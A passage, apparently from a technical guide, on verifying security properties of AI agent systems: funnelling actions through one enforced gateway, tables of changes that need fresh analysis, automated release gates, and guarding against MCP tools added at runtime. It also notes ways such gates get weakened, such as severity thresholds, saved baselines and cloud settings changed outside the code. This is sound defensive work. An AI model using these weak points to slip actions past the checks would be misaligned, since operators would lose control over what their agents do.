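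Enforcing the property at one point takes more work but leaves much less to verify. If no other program can contact customers, the analyst only has to check the gateway, whatever happens upstream. Wang and colleagues recommend putting such controls where an agent's different routes meet to execute an action. They also recommend checking the arguments, so that a permitted tool can't do something forbidden. A single enforcement point is usually the best choice for refunds and messages to customers.

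Closing the path makes sense for rarely used features. It gives the simplest proof, but the analyst still has to confirm that nothing can start the old code.

### Changes that require a new analysis

How much of the analysis to redo depends on what has changed:

| Change | Example | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | A new cache or retry | The path analysis |
| Tool | A refund tool gains a "repeat" option | The list of permitted actions, the labels and every path through the tool |
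| Model | The provider releases a new version | Measurements that depend on the model, but not a havoc proof |
| Filter | A new threshold or new weights | The miss rate and any proof about what the filter accepts |
| Preprocessing | A different text decoder | Range and preservation checks, and the filter's calibration |
| Configuration | Someone switches on asynchronous streaming | The path analysis, with the new settings |

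Upgrading the analyser can also change the result. Cui ran an older and a newer version of the AgentSecGraph scanner on identical agent code from five repositories, and the number of sensitive operations reported fell from 531 to 508. A team that upgrades its analyser should run both versions on the same code, explain any differences, and repeat the planted-defect tests.

### The analysis as a release gate

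People can forget to rerun an analysis, so a *release gate* runs the checks automatically and blocks a release that doesn't pass. Many checks are fast enough to run on every change. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, and AgentSecGraph took a median of 9.6 seconds per repository on a laptop. Slower checks can run overnight, as long as the release waits for their results.

The gate should pass a release only if the analyser reports that the property holds. If the gate only checked for alarms, a crashed analyser would let everything through because it raises none. The gate should also run the analyser on the planted defects and block the release if it misses one.

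Settings that make a gate more convenient can weaken it. Agent Audit lets a team choose how severe a finding must be to block a release, so less severe findings get through. It can also compare findings with a saved baseline, which helps a team that starts with hundreds of old findings, but a fault in the baseline may then never block a release. Each exception should have a named owner and an expiry date.

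Changes to settings in a cloud control panel usually bypass a gate that checks only the code. The company can keep those settings in the same repository as the code and deploy them from there, or it can read them from the live service at regular intervals and start a new analysis when they have changed.

### Graphs that change while the system runs

Some agents gain tools after release. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools, and a server can add a tool at any time. A release gate alone can't cover tools added after it runs.

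The simplest solution is to freeze the list of tools. The software then accepts only those in the analysed graph, so the graph stays the same until the next release.

If the agent needs new tools between releases, the software can run the analysis when a tool registers and make the tool available only if the new graph passes. Conversations in progress can keep the old tool list until they finish. Agent Audit can connect to a running MCP server and list its tools without executing them, which could supply part of the new graph. A daily scan is weaker, because a tool added in the morning could be used until the evening without being checked. The server's owner can also change what a tool does without changing its name or description, so the software should pin an exact version or assume that the tool can return anything.

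Some agents write their own workflows, so the analyst can't know the graph before the run starts. The analyst can represent everything the agent might call as a single stage, "any tool", and assume the worst about it. The property can still hold if every real action has to go through one enforced point. At the help desk, the agent could combine its tools in any order, but only the gateway could send a message or pay a refund, and it would run the same checks each time.
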